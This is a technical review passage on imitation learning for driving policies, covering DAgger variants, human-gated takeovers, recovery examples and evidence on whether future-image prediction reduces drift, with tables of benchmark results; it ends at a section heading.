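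Training on more of the human's own laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly identical, so they contained little about how to recover. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among the policies from all its rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

The result clearly shows that the cloned policy failed because its training data lacked the states it reached while driving. More of the same data would not have helped, and the same simple network drove perfectly once the data changed. But the kart trained and raced on one track, so the experiment tested drift without testing how well the policy drives on unfamiliar roads.

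DAgger also corrected a failure other than drift in a second game, Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy often ran up against an obstacle and stayed there, because the recordings contained no jumps from so close. This is more like the car that stops and never restarts than one that wanders out of its lane. In DAgger's later rounds, the expert labelled these stuck positions, and the policy learned to jump free without anyone first having to work out why Mario was stuck.

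Mixing made little difference to the final result. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, Mario covered 3,030 units per stage when β halved each round and 2,980 with no mixing. Learning was much slower when β fell by only a tenth each round.

### Labels from a person in a moving car

A program can supply the right action for any state on request, but a person in a car can't do so easily. When β is zero, the human's steering has no effect on the car. Ahn, Kim and Park (2022), in *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning*, point out that drivers judge how much more or less to turn than they are turning now, rather than choosing an absolute steering angle. Without feedback from the car, they have no basis for that judgment.

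Mixing the human's and the policy's controls can make matters worse. Suppose the car needs 2° of steering to return to its line, β is 0.5, and the policy steers straight ahead. The human's 2° reaches the road wheels only half the time. The car feels sluggish, so the human turns to 4°, and the label is now twice what it should be. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares this to pilots overcorrecting when an automatic system shares their controls, and warns that the combination can become unstable even if the human and the policy would each drive safely alone.

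DAgger is also dangerous to run on a real road. Its value comes from the states that a partly trained policy reaches by mistake, and those include being on the wrong side of the road.

Ahn and colleagues changed the human's label to a point in the camera image that the car should head for. The expert clicked on the point with a mouse, and a standard formula converted it into a steering angle. The correct point doesn't depend on how far the wheels are turned, so the expert can label a state while the network drives.

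One experiment tested DAgger on a real car in a parking lot, at up to 2.2 m/s. The first policy trained on 6,425 examples, about five minutes of driving. In each DAgger round, the software compared the expert's point with the network's and gave the expert control when the two were too far apart, with a further check on the network's uncertainty. Only the moments under expert control entered the data. The network's share of control rose from 44% in the first round to 90% in the fifth, and the number of new examples per round fell from 3,258 to 731. The five rounds together used about eight minutes of labels. The share of control measures agreement with the expert, not safety, and the method assumes stationary obstacles and no junctions. The car's low speed also gives the expert time to click a point.

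### Who decides when the expert takes over

SafeDAgger, introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), trains a second network that uses the driving network's internal features to predict whether its steering is within 0.05 of the expert's, on a scale from −1 to 1. When it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those frames need labels.

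The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator with seven training tracks, three test tracks and 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a program that knew every car's position. After three rounds, the SafeDAgger policy had perfect scores on the test tracks for laps completed and for damage from hitting other cars, while ordinary DAgger improved more slowly. Both had trained on the same number of new examples, 70,000 in all, so more data doesn't explain the advantage. The DAgger examples were selected at random from up to 390,000 states a round. SafeDAgger's advantage could have come from choosing harder examples or from letting the expert interrupt bad drives, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

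The second network can also supervise the car after training. With this supervision, even the first cloned policy drove perfectly, and the expert took over 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with traffic. However, the network predicts when the policy and the expert would steer differently, which isn't the same as predicting danger, and it ignores braking. Its first training data come from the expert's drives, so it may misjudge unfamiliar states, where its warning matters most. Zhang and Cho argue that telling safe states from unsafe ones is easier than steering. That seems plausible for telling an empty road from a crowded one, but less so for recognizing that a car slightly off line is unsafe.

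In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The human then takes full control, drives back to safety, and returns the car to the policy. The method collects training data only during these recoveries. Because the human is driving the car, the labels are as natural as those in ordinary cloning.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars about 30 m apart. The policy received exact distances instead of images. All the policies started with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and received 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose performance became erratic in later rounds as the policy took more control. They suspect that the human's labels had got worse by then, but they didn't measure this.

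They repeated the test in a real car, with the road and the parked cars simulated. Over roughly a kilometre with each policy, the counts were:

| Policy | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues treat these numbers as weak evidence. The difference between one departure and none is not meaningful, but the difference between six and one is more suggestive.

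Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a warning threshold, based on the policy's average uncertainty at the later ones. They measured uncertainty as the spread in outputs across the group of networks that made up the policy. Simulated drives that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it, and 20 times as many road departures. This measure would miss a fault that all the networks shared.

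Human takeovers have their own drawbacks. Ahn and colleagues argue that experts step in too early because they are uncomfortable letting a car approach an obstacle, so the data contain too few of the situations that matter. The data also omit the moments before the takeover, when the policy was making its mistake. DAgger's guarantee does not apply without modification, because the human, rather than the policy, controls which states the car reaches during the recovery. The human must also react in time, which is feasible on a quiet road at 5 m/s, but a driver has much less time to react on a motorway.

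### The recorded drive as teacher

In a simulator, nobody is in danger and a program can supply the labels. The easiest label to produce is the path the human drove in the original recording, reused for states the human never reached.

Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, train this way. Their network uses a map and the recent movements of the road users around a car, but no camera images, to predict the car's path for the next six seconds. During training, the car follows the first two seconds of the predicted path, and the network predicts again from the car's new position, then once more two seconds later. Training compares every prediction with the remainder of the same recorded path. If the car has drifted to the right of that path, the remainder lies to its left, so the network learns to return.

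The second prediction depends on the first, because the first moved the car. Training can therefore reduce the second error either by improving the second prediction or by changing the first so that the car reaches an easier position. Yadav and colleagues call the latter "regretting" a mistake, and they block it by treating the car's new position as fixed. DAgger does the same, since it stores the states it reaches as ordinary data. Without the block, each network had the fewest collisions when it replanned at the interval used in training. With the block, networks also worked well when they replanned more often than in training. This pattern fits the regret explanation, which Yadav and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

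The table gives the percentage of six-second drives with a collision. "Ordinary" training uses recorded states only:

| Dataset | One plan for 6 s, ordinary | One plan for 6 s, own states added | New plan every 0.5 s, ordinary | New plan every 0.5 s, own states added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.97 | 2.96 | 3.95 | 3.08 |
| DeepScenario | 2.23 | 1.90 | 4.46 | 2.92 |
| Argoverse 2 | 1.64 | 1.69 | 2.84 | 2.35 |

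Every network here collided more when it replanned more often, although frequent replanning ought to make driving safer. Each new plan starts from a state that the network's own driving produced, so frequent replanning exposes it to more of its own mistakes. Training on such states removed nearly nine-tenths of the increase in collisions on nuScenes and around half on DeepScenario and Argoverse 2. With a new plan every half second, it also reduced departures from the road by 67% on nuScenes, 61% on DeepScenario and 10% on Argoverse 2.

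The timing of the collisions is good evidence that the training reduced compounding and not just error in general. On nuScenes, the two kinds of network collided equally often for the first 1.5 seconds. A gap in collision rate then opened and reached 1.7 percentage points by the sixth second.

A recorded path is a poor label once the car has drifted far from it. If the car reaches a junction two seconds after the human did, following the recording would mean rushing to catch up. Yadav and colleagues looked for abrupt corrections and found fewer violations of their jerk limit than with ordinary training, but each drive lasted six seconds, which leaves little time for serious errors to develop. The other road users also repeated their recorded movements. An attempt to simulate their reactions failed because the simulated drivers mostly reproduced the recording.

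Two other recent methods use different sources of labels. RoaD, which Garcia-Cobo and colleagues introduced in 2025, guides the policy's simulated drives towards the recorded human path and uses them as demonstrations. The policy learns from its own actions, selected for staying near the human's path. Yadav and colleagues object that the drives have to stay close to that path, whereas their own method lets the car drift freely.

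OPTED, from September 2026, uses a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. A camera-based student drives in AlpaSim, and the teacher labels the states the student reaches, without needing rendered images. DriveZero's teacher, by contrast, labelled mostly recorded frames. A teacher that learned by trial and error can give sensible labels for states that no human driver was ever in. Gao and colleagues' tests of models on turns don't cover RoaD or OPTED, because neither had runnable code and weights available at the time.

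### Teaching a lane-keeping model to turn

Gao and colleagues used DAgger to train the policy they entered in their own turn benchmark, then removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. They started from openpilot's lane-keeping model, which was not designed for turns at junctions. They froze its vision network and trained only the layers after it and a small added network for route and speed, which together make up 5% of the parameters.

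In the offline first stage, the policy trained on recorded human drives, including some recovery examples in which the car was shifted off the recorded path. In the second stage, the policy drove through 719 AlpaSim scenes not used in any test. A program with access to the map labelled each state the policy reached with a path back to the line the human had followed in the lane. Each new training run added the states from the preceding round of driving. There was one round in scenes from the nuPlan dataset and four in AlpaSim. Collecting these data took about 28 hours on a GPU, and the final training run took about one hour.

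The labels cover only the car's sideways position. The policy keeps its own speed, which hand-written rules then limit, as in Lao Siji.

On AlpaSim, the share of turns passed rose from 19% for the original model to 51% after the offline stage and 76% after the closed-loop stage. The share also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM, neither of which was used in training.

The closed-loop stage had added the speed rules as well as the new states, so Gao and colleagues removed each separately. Without the speed rules, the overall AlpaSim score dropped by 0.12, but the number of turns passed didn't change measurably. Without the labelled states from the policy's own drives, the share of turns passed fell by 9, 14 and 15 percentage points on the three benchmarks, and each 95% interval excluded zero. These states made up only about 12 of the 128 examples in each training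 batch, and the policy trained without them still had the artificial recovery examples, so the policy learned something from the states it reached itself that it had not learned from the artificial ones.

The labelled states don't account for the whole improvement, however. The closed-loop stage added 25 points on AlpaSim, and removing the labelled states took away only about a third of that gain on any comparable scale. The final run also lasted nearly twice as long as the offline one, and it included a second group of states from the policy's drives. These had no path as a label, so training only penalised plans that left the road or came too close to other road users.

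Not all of the gain comes from better turning. After the offline stage, the car never reached 13% of the junctions on Odyssey. On the turns that both versions reached, the closed-loop stage added only 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.6 to 12.9. Most of the gain on Odyssey came from staying on the route long enough to reach the junctions. HUGSIM gives better evidence about turning, because each drive starts 25 or 40 m before the junction.

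HUGSIM is also the cleaner test of transfer, because 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes overlap with drives that the policy had trained on. A comparison with other models showed no sign that the overlap helped the policy, but it could have detected only a large advantage.

### Pushing the car off line afterwards

The finished policy still failed many turns, often because of small heading errors inside the junction, so Gao and colleagues trained it further to correct them. They pushed the simulated car off its line on the approach to junctions and inside them, and labelled each example with the path back over the next second and a half. These 9,091 recovery examples made up a quarter of each batch for 12,000 further training steps. As a control, they also trained a policy for another 12,000 steps without new data.

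Retraining on the recovery examples helped the policy with the problem they covered, recovering from a push. With an injected push, the retrained policy drove 23 of 27 AlpaSim turns without incident, compared with 14 for the control. Without a push, the retrained policy did no better than the control on any benchmark, and on HUGSIM it passed 17 percentage points fewer turns.

The cause appears to have been a shortcut. The policy also receives its route, and in the training scenes the route ran along the correct lane, so the easiest way back after a push was to steer for the route. Odyssey supplies a coarser route that often lies outside the lane at corners. Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with a route that was wrong by up to 3 m in two drives out of three, to force the policy to rely on the image:

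| Further training | Pushed turns driven cleanly (of 27) | Plan's shift when the route moves 1.75 m | Clean Odyssey turns kept (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | 14 | 17% of the route's shift | 10 (a shorter control run) |
| Recovery examples | 23 | 38% | 2 |
| Recovery examples with an unreliable route | 21 | 18% | 6 |

When the policy trained on plain recovery examples received an accurate route instead, it kept 11 of the 12 turns, which strongly supports this explanation.

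The unreliable route at first appeared to work. Gao and colleagues trained two versions, each from three separately trained copies of the policy, and these passed 8 and 9 points more Odyssey turns than the policies they started from. But the control, trained without new data, also passed 9 points more Odyssey turns after 12,000 steps than after 6,000. Compared with this longer control, which exists for only one of the three copies, none of the recovery data brought a detectable gain in turns. If the versions had been compared only with their starting policies, the new data would have been credited with a gain that probably came from more training.

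Gao and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to turn from the states it reached by its own driving, and that the pushes taught it to recover from being pushed. The experiments mostly support this, but they don't compare the two kinds of data on equal terms. The policy trained on 273,423 labelled states from its own drives and only 9,091 after pushes, and the pushes came last, when the easier improvements had already been made. A fairer test would train two copies of the offline policy, one on each kind of state, with the same number of states for both.

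### What the teacher and the simulator leave out

DAgger makes a policy more like its teacher, so the policy takes on the teacher's gaps. In Gao and colleagues' study, the teacher is a map program that gives a path back to the middle of the lane but no label for speed, the only possible cause of failed turns that their earlier tests did not rule out. Their policy also drove through 27 of the 64 red lights it met on its approach to Odyssey junctions. The other models they counted did about as badly, so DAgger isn't the cause, but the policy can't learn to stop from labels that only show a path back to the middle of the lane.

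The simulator also limits the method, because the states a policy reaches in simulation match those it would reach on the road only if the simulated images, car response and other drivers match the real ones. The policy made turns much less reliably in HUGSIM than in AlpaSim, where it had trained. Within HUGSIM, it passed 69% of its starts in scenes from one dataset and 45% in scenes from another.

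The policy also still falls well short of the replayed human drives on all three benchmarks. The comparison is imperfect because a replay can't react to the vehicles that HUGSIM adds. Gao and colleagues plan to have people drive the same turns in the simulators.

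## The argument for predicting future images

Recovery examples and DAgger need a person or a program to supply the right action for states the expert never reached. Future-image prediction needs no such labels, because every recorded video already contains the images that come next. A network that learns to predict those images may learn more about the road and so drift less. Whether it drifts less depends on how the driving system uses the predictions, and the term *world model* covers at least four different uses.

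### Four uses of a predictor

The simplest is to add a second term to the cloning loss:

L = L_action + λ · L_future

L_action is the cloning loss, L_future measures the error in the predicted images, and λ is the weight on that error. Prediction is an auxiliary task, used only to improve the features that both tasks share. *Drive-HWM* (2026) trains its policy this way, and the policy can skip image generation while driving.

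Some systems use future-image prediction both as a training task and as a source of input for choosing actions. In *Multi-task Learning with Future States for Vision-based Autonomous Driving*, Kim, Lee and colleagues gave the action loss a weight of 0.5 and the future-image loss 0.15. They also fed the image predictor's internal features to the layers that output later actions, so removing the predictor would also remove an input to those layers.

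A predictor can also do the planning. A video model v proposes the next image o′, and an *inverse dynamics model* h infers the action that links the present image o to it. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, write the resulting policy as

π(a | o) = ∫ h(a | o, o′) · v(o′ | o) do′

The integral averages over the possible next images, weighted by their probability. Inferring the action is easier than predicting the image, because two successive images show how the car moved. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that estimates a car's turn rate from video with an average error of about 0.12° per second. For the example car at 20 m/s, that corresponds to an error of 0.016° at the front wheels, far less than the 0.2° bias that took the car out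 of its lane.

Another use is to compare several candidate actions by their predicted outcomes. The predictor F now takes an action as well as an image, and the system chooses

k* = argmax over k of R( F(o, a_k), a_k )

where R is a score for safety, progress and comfort. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses a score built much like PDMS. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) instead scores actions during training, in recorded scenes, and then teaches a camera policy from the scores. It assumes that the car's actions affect only the car itself.

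Finally, F can replace the simulator. The policy acts, F generates the next image, and training minimises

Σ ℓ( π(o_t), â_t ), with o_(t+1) = F( o_t, π(o_t) )

where â_t is the correct action for the state the policy has reached. This is the only one of the four uses that changes which states the policy trains on. It still needs a source for â_t, as DAgger does.

### Four premises

The case for the auxiliary loss goes like this:

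1. Steering labels contain too little information about the scene to teach a network good features.
2. Predicting the next images requires knowing where the car is and how it is moving.
3. Features learned this way stay valid when the car is off course.
4. A policy with valid features will steer back.

Premises 1 and 2 could explain why prediction improves driving in states the expert visits. The claim that it reduces drift also depends on premises 3 and 4, which are harder to defend.

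### Do steering labels teach too little?

*ExploreVLA* (2026) attributes a central weakness of current driving models to sparse training signals, and trains its network to generate future colour images and depth maps as well as a path. A steering label is one number, usually close to zero in Kieto's recordings, while a colour image of 512 by 320 pixels contains nearly half a million numbers. But most of those numbers repeat their neighbours, so the count exaggerates how much more a network can learn from the image.

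The premise was also more convincing when driving networks started from random weights. Many now start from a vision network that has already learned general features from a large image collection, so the steering labels only have to teach the policy how to use those features. In *ReDrive*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that general features are valuable and argue for adding future prediction to them. The case for prediction then depends on how much it adds to features that are already good.

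The answer may depend on what information is missing from the recordings. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) compares features learned by cloning with features learned by inferring actions from pairs of observations (inverse dynamics). The inverse-dynamics features were clearly better when the recordings covered several tasks and the task couldn't be identified from the network's input, but the gap largely disappeared when it could.

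Even if steering labels teach too little, other training targets could make up the difference. Goff and colleagues trained their vision network to find lane lines, road edges and the car ahead. *AdaPolicy* (2026) claims that a robot policy can gain foresight by predicting its later actions, without future images. So premise 1 supports extra targets in general, and future images are only one candidate.

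### What a predictor has to know

A network can predict the next image by simply repeating the current one, so a low prediction error means little unless it is compared with the error from repetition. *Practical Issues of Action-conditioned Next Image Prediction* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison on real driving video, using networks that received recent images and the car's steering, braking and acceleration. Repeating the last frame gave a mean squared error of 0.0079. The best network reduced this to 0.00036, so it must have learned something about motion, but a recurrent network with 71 million parameters reached only 0.0073, barely better than repetition.

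A network could also learn about motion without learning the car's position in its lane. One of the models in that comparison builds the next image by shifting and blending parts of the current one, which requires predicting how the pixels move but may not require locating the lane. Lane position becomes useful if the network doesn't receive the steering and has to predict what the driver will do. In that case, however, the network learns from the next image roughly what it already learned from the steering label.

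Drive-HWM says that predicting images also protects the policy from shortcuts. It isn't obvious that this protection extends to the copycat problem, because past motion helps predict the next image just as it helps predict the next action.

Few of an image's pixels show what matters most for safety. In a 512 by 320 image with a 60° field of view, a pedestrian 30 m away covers about 185 of the 163,840 pixels, or 0.1%. A predictor could leave the pedestrian out with almost no increase in its error. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* therefore gives extra weight to the regions around other road users. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *ReSim*. Their model learns by removing noise from video, and at low noise levels it could do this by averaging neighbouring frames, without learning how anything moves. They trained it more often on very noisy video,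 where averaging doesn't work.

Other developers avoid predicting pixels. *SparseWAM* (2026) argues that predicting full video forces a network to model much more visual detail than driving decisions need, and it predicts a compact set of features instead. The network then doesn't have to draw every leaf, but if it also produces the features it is trained to predict, it can make them constant and score perfectly while learning nothing. The training has to prevent this.

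### Away from the expert's path

The predictor learns from the same recordings as the policy, so it has the same covariate shift. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* shows the effect in 100 dashcam scenes in which the recording car crashed. The paper gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, the image from half a second before the collision and the path the car really took. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the scenes and GEM in 12. Most often, the generated car left the given path, for example by slowing down. In other scenes, the other vehicle sped away or vanished.

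Training on real accident videos as well as routine driving raised the figure to 86 of 100, but false collisions appeared in 8% of routine clips from the same source. The training also put extra weight on road users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. *StressDream* (2026) reports the same limitation for a driving model that had not been trained on collisions.

An imminent crash half a second away is much further from a predictor's training data than a car slightly off course, and a network that predicts the wrong images might still have useful internal features. In a milder test, Goff and colleagues instructed their predictor, trained on about 6,700 hours of driving, to generate video of the car moving half a metre sideways over 25 frames. The car moved in the right direction but not the full distance. The predictor also received images from later in the recorded drive,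 which may have kept the car closer to the recorded path.

There is also a theoretical objection. In the setting that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, the recordings already contain every state and action, so a loss for predicting the next states adds no information, and the worst-case lower bound for simple policies still applies. However, a video model can bring in knowledge that the learner in the theorem lacks, such as how cars move in millions of other clips.

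### From a good feature to a good correction

Even if premises 1 to 3 all hold, and prediction has given the network a feature that measures the car's offset to the centimetre, on course and off, the policy still has to learn how to use that feature. In the steering example, that means estimating k1. If the driver kept close to the line, this is no easier than before, because no label shows how to steer back from further away.

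Predicting the next state can make that estimate more accurate if the recorded actions contain more measurement noise than the recorded states. *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions* (2025) reaches this result for a linear system whose response to control is known, by adding the error in the next state to the usual action error in the training loss. A faulty steering sensor could cause such noise, but a driver's real wobbles are not measurement noise, because they move the car and so appear in the next state as well.

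The most defensible premise is a weaker one, that good features let a policy learn more from each recovery example. If this is true, predicting future images should help most when the training data already contain some recoveries, and it would supplement the earlier remedies.

### A car one metre off its line

The example car is now 1 m left of its line, travelling parallel to the road at 20 m/s. Its predictor was trained only on expert driving. What should the predicted images show?

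It depends on whether the predictor receives the car's own action. A *passive* predictor receives only images. An *action-conditioned* predictor also receives the steering. The two are related by

p(o′ | o) = Σ p(o′ | o, a) · π_E(a | o), summed over actions a

where π_E is the expert. Passive prediction therefore has the expert's choices built into it. It estimates what comes next if an expert is driving, which is not the situation of a car that has just drifted off line by itself.

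An expert with the gains from the steering table would turn the wheels 0.57° to the right, which would leave the car 0.66 m off line after one second and 0.30 m after two. A passive predictor that had learned the expert's steering rule perfectly would show the car returning along that path. If the policy steers straight ahead instead, the car will still be 1 m off line after two seconds, so the prediction will be wrong.

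This error is harmful in a system that watches for danger, because the images show a safe return that won't happen. But the same images are a good plan for a system that plans by prediction, and the inverse dynamics model can infer the right steering from them. This works even when the car is off course, because steering affects its motion in the same way when it is a metre too far to the left.

But a predictor trained on these recordings may not show the car returning gradually to the middle of its lane. It might put the car back in the middle in the next frame, because cars are nearly always there. No steering angle could move the car a metre sideways in a tenth of a second, so the inferred action would be meaningless. Or it might show the car completing a lane change, because drivers a metre from the centre are often changing lanes. Planning from those images would take the car into the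 next lane.

Goff and colleagues directly report that their model, which predicts a path as well as images, showed no tendency to recover from a bad state without further help, though they give no figures for this. To help it, they gave it one second of video from later in the recorded drive, so that the predicted path has to end where the human ended up. They call this *future anchoring*. It can produce labels for training in a simulator, but it can't be used on the road because a car has no video of its own future.

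Past frames can make compounding errors worse. In the recordings, when a car moves steadily left, its driver usually wants to go left. After two seconds of accidental leftward drift, the history looks the same, so a passive predictor continues the drift. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. It proposes treating those actions as interventions, so that the agent draws evidence only from their effects.

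When an action-conditioned predictor receives "steer straight" for a car that is a metre to the left, it should show the car still a metre to the left, not back in its lane. Learning this requires data in which similar positions occur with different actions, and expert recordings contain few such examples. Near the line, the expert's steering can be roughly inferred from the image, so a predictor can achieve a low error while largely ignoring the action it receives. Yang, Chitta and colleagues tackled this by adding 88,000 clips from CARLA to 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 4 million clips of online driving video. In some of the CARLA clips, a driver program chose its steering and speed at random.

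Even a correct prediction does not by itself bring the car back into its lane. When the system scores candidates, R has to penalise being out of lane, and at least one candidate has to lead back. When the policy trains inside the predictor, the labels have to show how to return to the lane. Of the four uses of prediction, the auxiliary loss has the weakest argument for correcting drift, because it supplies neither a score nor a label.

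### What would count against each use

Morin and colleagues show that with unlimited data and large enough networks, planning by prediction and cloning both recover the expert's policy. But planning by prediction needs fewer recordings with action labels, because h is often simpler to learn than the policy. Their bound on the policy's error assumes a perfect video model and averages over only the expert's states, so it doesn't limit the error once the car is off course. If planning by prediction reduces drift even when every frame has a label, there must be another explanation.

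| Use | Expected result if it reduces drift | Control that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | After a push off line, the policy returns more often than one with λ = 0 | The same network, data and training time, with a different extra target: the present image, lane lines or later actions |
| Planning by prediction | From a displaced start, the video shows a gradual return and the car follows it | Cloning on the same videos, with missing actions filled in by the same inverse dynamics model |
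| Scoring candidates | The system picks a path back to the lane when one is available | The same candidates and score, with the predicted images swapped between candidates, or with a bicycle model instead of images |
| Training inside the predictor | The policy drifts less in a different simulator or on a road | The same number of recovery examples made by formula |

Reconstructing the present image is a useful comparison because the present image has as many pixels as a future one but doesn't show what happens next. If reconstructing it helps the policy just as much, the benefit comes from learning more about the scene rather than from predicting the future. Both policies also have to start from the same pretrained network. Otherwise, a video model pretrained on millions of clips may drive better for that reason alone, even if the prediction loss in the driving stage contributes nothing.

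## Evidence from policies that learn to predict the future

Finding out whether prediction improves a policy requires training it with and without the prediction task and changing nothing else. Kim and colleagues reported in 2020 that their policy, which predicts future images as well as actions, had higher success rates in CARLA than earlier policies. But the policy controlled the car with a weighted average of actions predicted for several moments, which could steady the driving even if the policy didn't predict images.

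Leaderboards are even less useful for judging whether learning to predict the future helps. *NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three PDMS scores for one earlier method, DriveVLA-W0: 85.3 and 88.4 with two different pretrained networks, and 93.0 when only the best of six plans counts. These differences are larger than the usual effect of learning to predict the future, which is less than a point in controlled comparisons.

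### Image prediction and the amount of data

*DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes in images and text and outputs a planned path. Li and colleagues argue that training on path labels alone leaves most of the network's capacity unused, so they also train it to predict future images, a step it can skip while driving. They compared training with and without image prediction on NAVSIM and on an in-house dataset 680 times larger, and found that its benefit grew with the amount of data.

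The gap widened with more recordings, which fits the first premise of the case for prediction, that path labels contain too little information about the scene. If the only problem were too few labels, more recordings should have narrowed the gap. But each added recording also brings more images to learn from, and outsiders can't check results on private data. A comparison with path labels alone also doesn't show that the images had to come from the future.

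### Present scenes do as well as future ones

Fan and colleagues put the future to a more direct test. They started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned both to interpret images and to generate them. From the views of three forward-facing cameras, their policy plans ten waypoints over the next five seconds. They trained it on driving alone, and then on driving plus one of three extra tasks:

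- generating the front-camera image one second ahead
- generating a *semantic map* of that future view, a picture in which colours mark eight categories of road surface, road user and the like
- generating the semantic map of the present view

The layers that output the path have no access to the generated image, and the car doesn't generate one while driving. Image prediction can therefore improve the driving only through the features it shares with the planner.

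The main text of the paper reports one training run per task, and its appendix adds two more with different random seeds. These are the PDMS scores on NAVSIM v1:

| Extra task | Seed 41 | Seed 42 (main text) | Seed 43 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.21 | 88.11 | 88.37 | 88.23 |
| Camera image, 1 s ahead | 88.47 | 88.40 | 88.62 | 88.50 |
| Semantic map, 1 s ahead | 88.39 | 88.67 | 88.45 | 88.50 |
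| Semantic map, present | 88.44 | 88.82 | 88.65 | 88.64 |

Policies trained with an extra task did better than the policy trained only to drive in all three runs, though by as little as 0.08. The ranking among the extra tasks is less reliable. In the main text's scores, maps beat images and the present beats the future, but those scores come from seed 42, which was the worst of the three runs for driving alone and for the future image, and the best for both maps. Over all three runs, the two future tasks tie and the present map leads them by only 0.14, while repeated runs of the same policy have a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19.

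So learning to label the scene in front of the car helped the policy at least as much as learning to predict the scene a second later. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction helps because it teaches anticipation. It fits the simpler explanation that almost any detailed visual target improves the shared features a little.

The present map has an unfair advantage over the future image, though. Fan and colleagues made the maps with a separate network trained on human-labelled street scenes, so the maps contain knowledge that isn't in the raw video. Comparing the present and future maps is fairer because only the moment differs, and the present map did better in all three runs, by 0.05 to 0.20.

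The policy may also have predicted the future too poorly to benefit from doing so. Fan and colleagues suggest that the original model's training put little emphasis on motion, and their sample predictions look like the right street but have vehicles in the wrong places. A network that predicted traffic well might gain more. Fan and colleagues also didn't run a control in which the policy reconstructs the present camera image, a task that needs no outside labels.

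All of these effects are small compared with those of ordinary design choices. Writing the path as text coordinates instead of learned tokens lowered the policy's score by 5.55 points. Attaching the present-map task through a separate image generator, as DriveVLA-W0 does, gave a score of 88.28, no better than some runs with no extra task. On a second set of recordings, from Waymo, the present-map task reduced the average distance from the human path over five seconds from 2.77 m to 2.65 m, but a score based on human ratings of the paths fell slightly, from 7.89 to 7.83.

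*ForeDrive* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from prediction as an extra loss. Its policy plans from a single front-camera image, and its predictor estimates image features one, two, three and four seconds ahead. Adding only the prediction loss raised the PDMS from 88.9 to 89.0. The gain was 0.3 with a smaller vision network and 0.1 with a larger one. Each gain came from a single run, and three runs of the full policy differed by up to 0.2.

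### Predictions that depend on the path

The clearest gains come from a closed-loop test in which the predictor also received the car's path. In *TrajWAM*, Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters to write out its reasoning and four waypoints, which a controller follows. The model also learns to predict features of a bird's-eye picture of the scene, rather than camera images, for the present and for four moments up to two seconds ahead. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, computes the target features. The CARLA simulator can supply such pictures easily, but a real car would have to build them from a map and the objects it had detected.

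During training, the predictor receives the path that the expert drove, so it doesn't have to infer what the driver will do next. The model computes its waypoints before this path enters, so it can't copy them from the path. The car doesn't use the predictor while driving.

Recordings show what followed the expert's path and nothing else. To make the predictor respond to other paths too, Fang and colleagues distort the expert's path, generate a second prediction from it, and penalise the network if the two predictions are too similar:

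loss = L_action + 2 · L_future + 0.5 · max(0, 0.05 − D)

Here D is the average difference between the two predictions. This *separation* term only rewards the model for making the predictions differ, and contains no information about where the distorted path would lead. Each waypoint in a distorted path also moves sideways by a random amount, typically 2 m, independently of its neighbours, which produces a zigzag no car could follow.

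Fang and colleagues gave four copies of one network 24 more epochs of training, each with a different combination of losses. They ran all 220 Bench2Drive routes once per copy, then trained a second set of copies and ran both sets on a fixed selection of 120 routes:

| Further training | Driving Score, 220 routes | Routes without infraction | Driving Score, 120 routes, mean of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
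| Driving only | 86.22 | 157 | 82.90 |
| With future features, no path given | 85.34 | 161 | 82.30 |
| With future features, path given | 89.34 | 164 | 86.40 |
| Same, with separation | 91.53 | 166 | 88.45 |

Predicting the future without a path slightly lowered the Driving Score on both sets of routes. Predicting it with the path raised the score by about three points over driving-only training, and separation added about two more. On the 120 routes, the full method scored 5.55 points higher than driving-only training, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 7.5. Its share of routes without an infraction was 4.2 percentage points higher, but the interval, from −0.8 to 9.2, includes zero. Both intervals account for chance variation in which routes were tested, but not for variation between training runs, of which there are only two.

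The comparison lacks a policy with no training in prediction, because all four copies, including the one then trained only on driving, started from a network that had already learned to predict future features without a path. The network may have already learned what it could from that task, which would explain why more training on it added nothing.

A control experiment by Fang and colleagues supports the idea that the path matters. When they retrained the full method with expert paths borrowed from other scenes, the score on the 120 routes fell from 88.45 to 84.20. The network therefore learned something from how a path and its scene fit together. But the mismatched version still scored 1.3 points higher than driving-only training, so part of the gain may come from the method's added components rather than from correct information about the future.

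### Better driving without better forecasts

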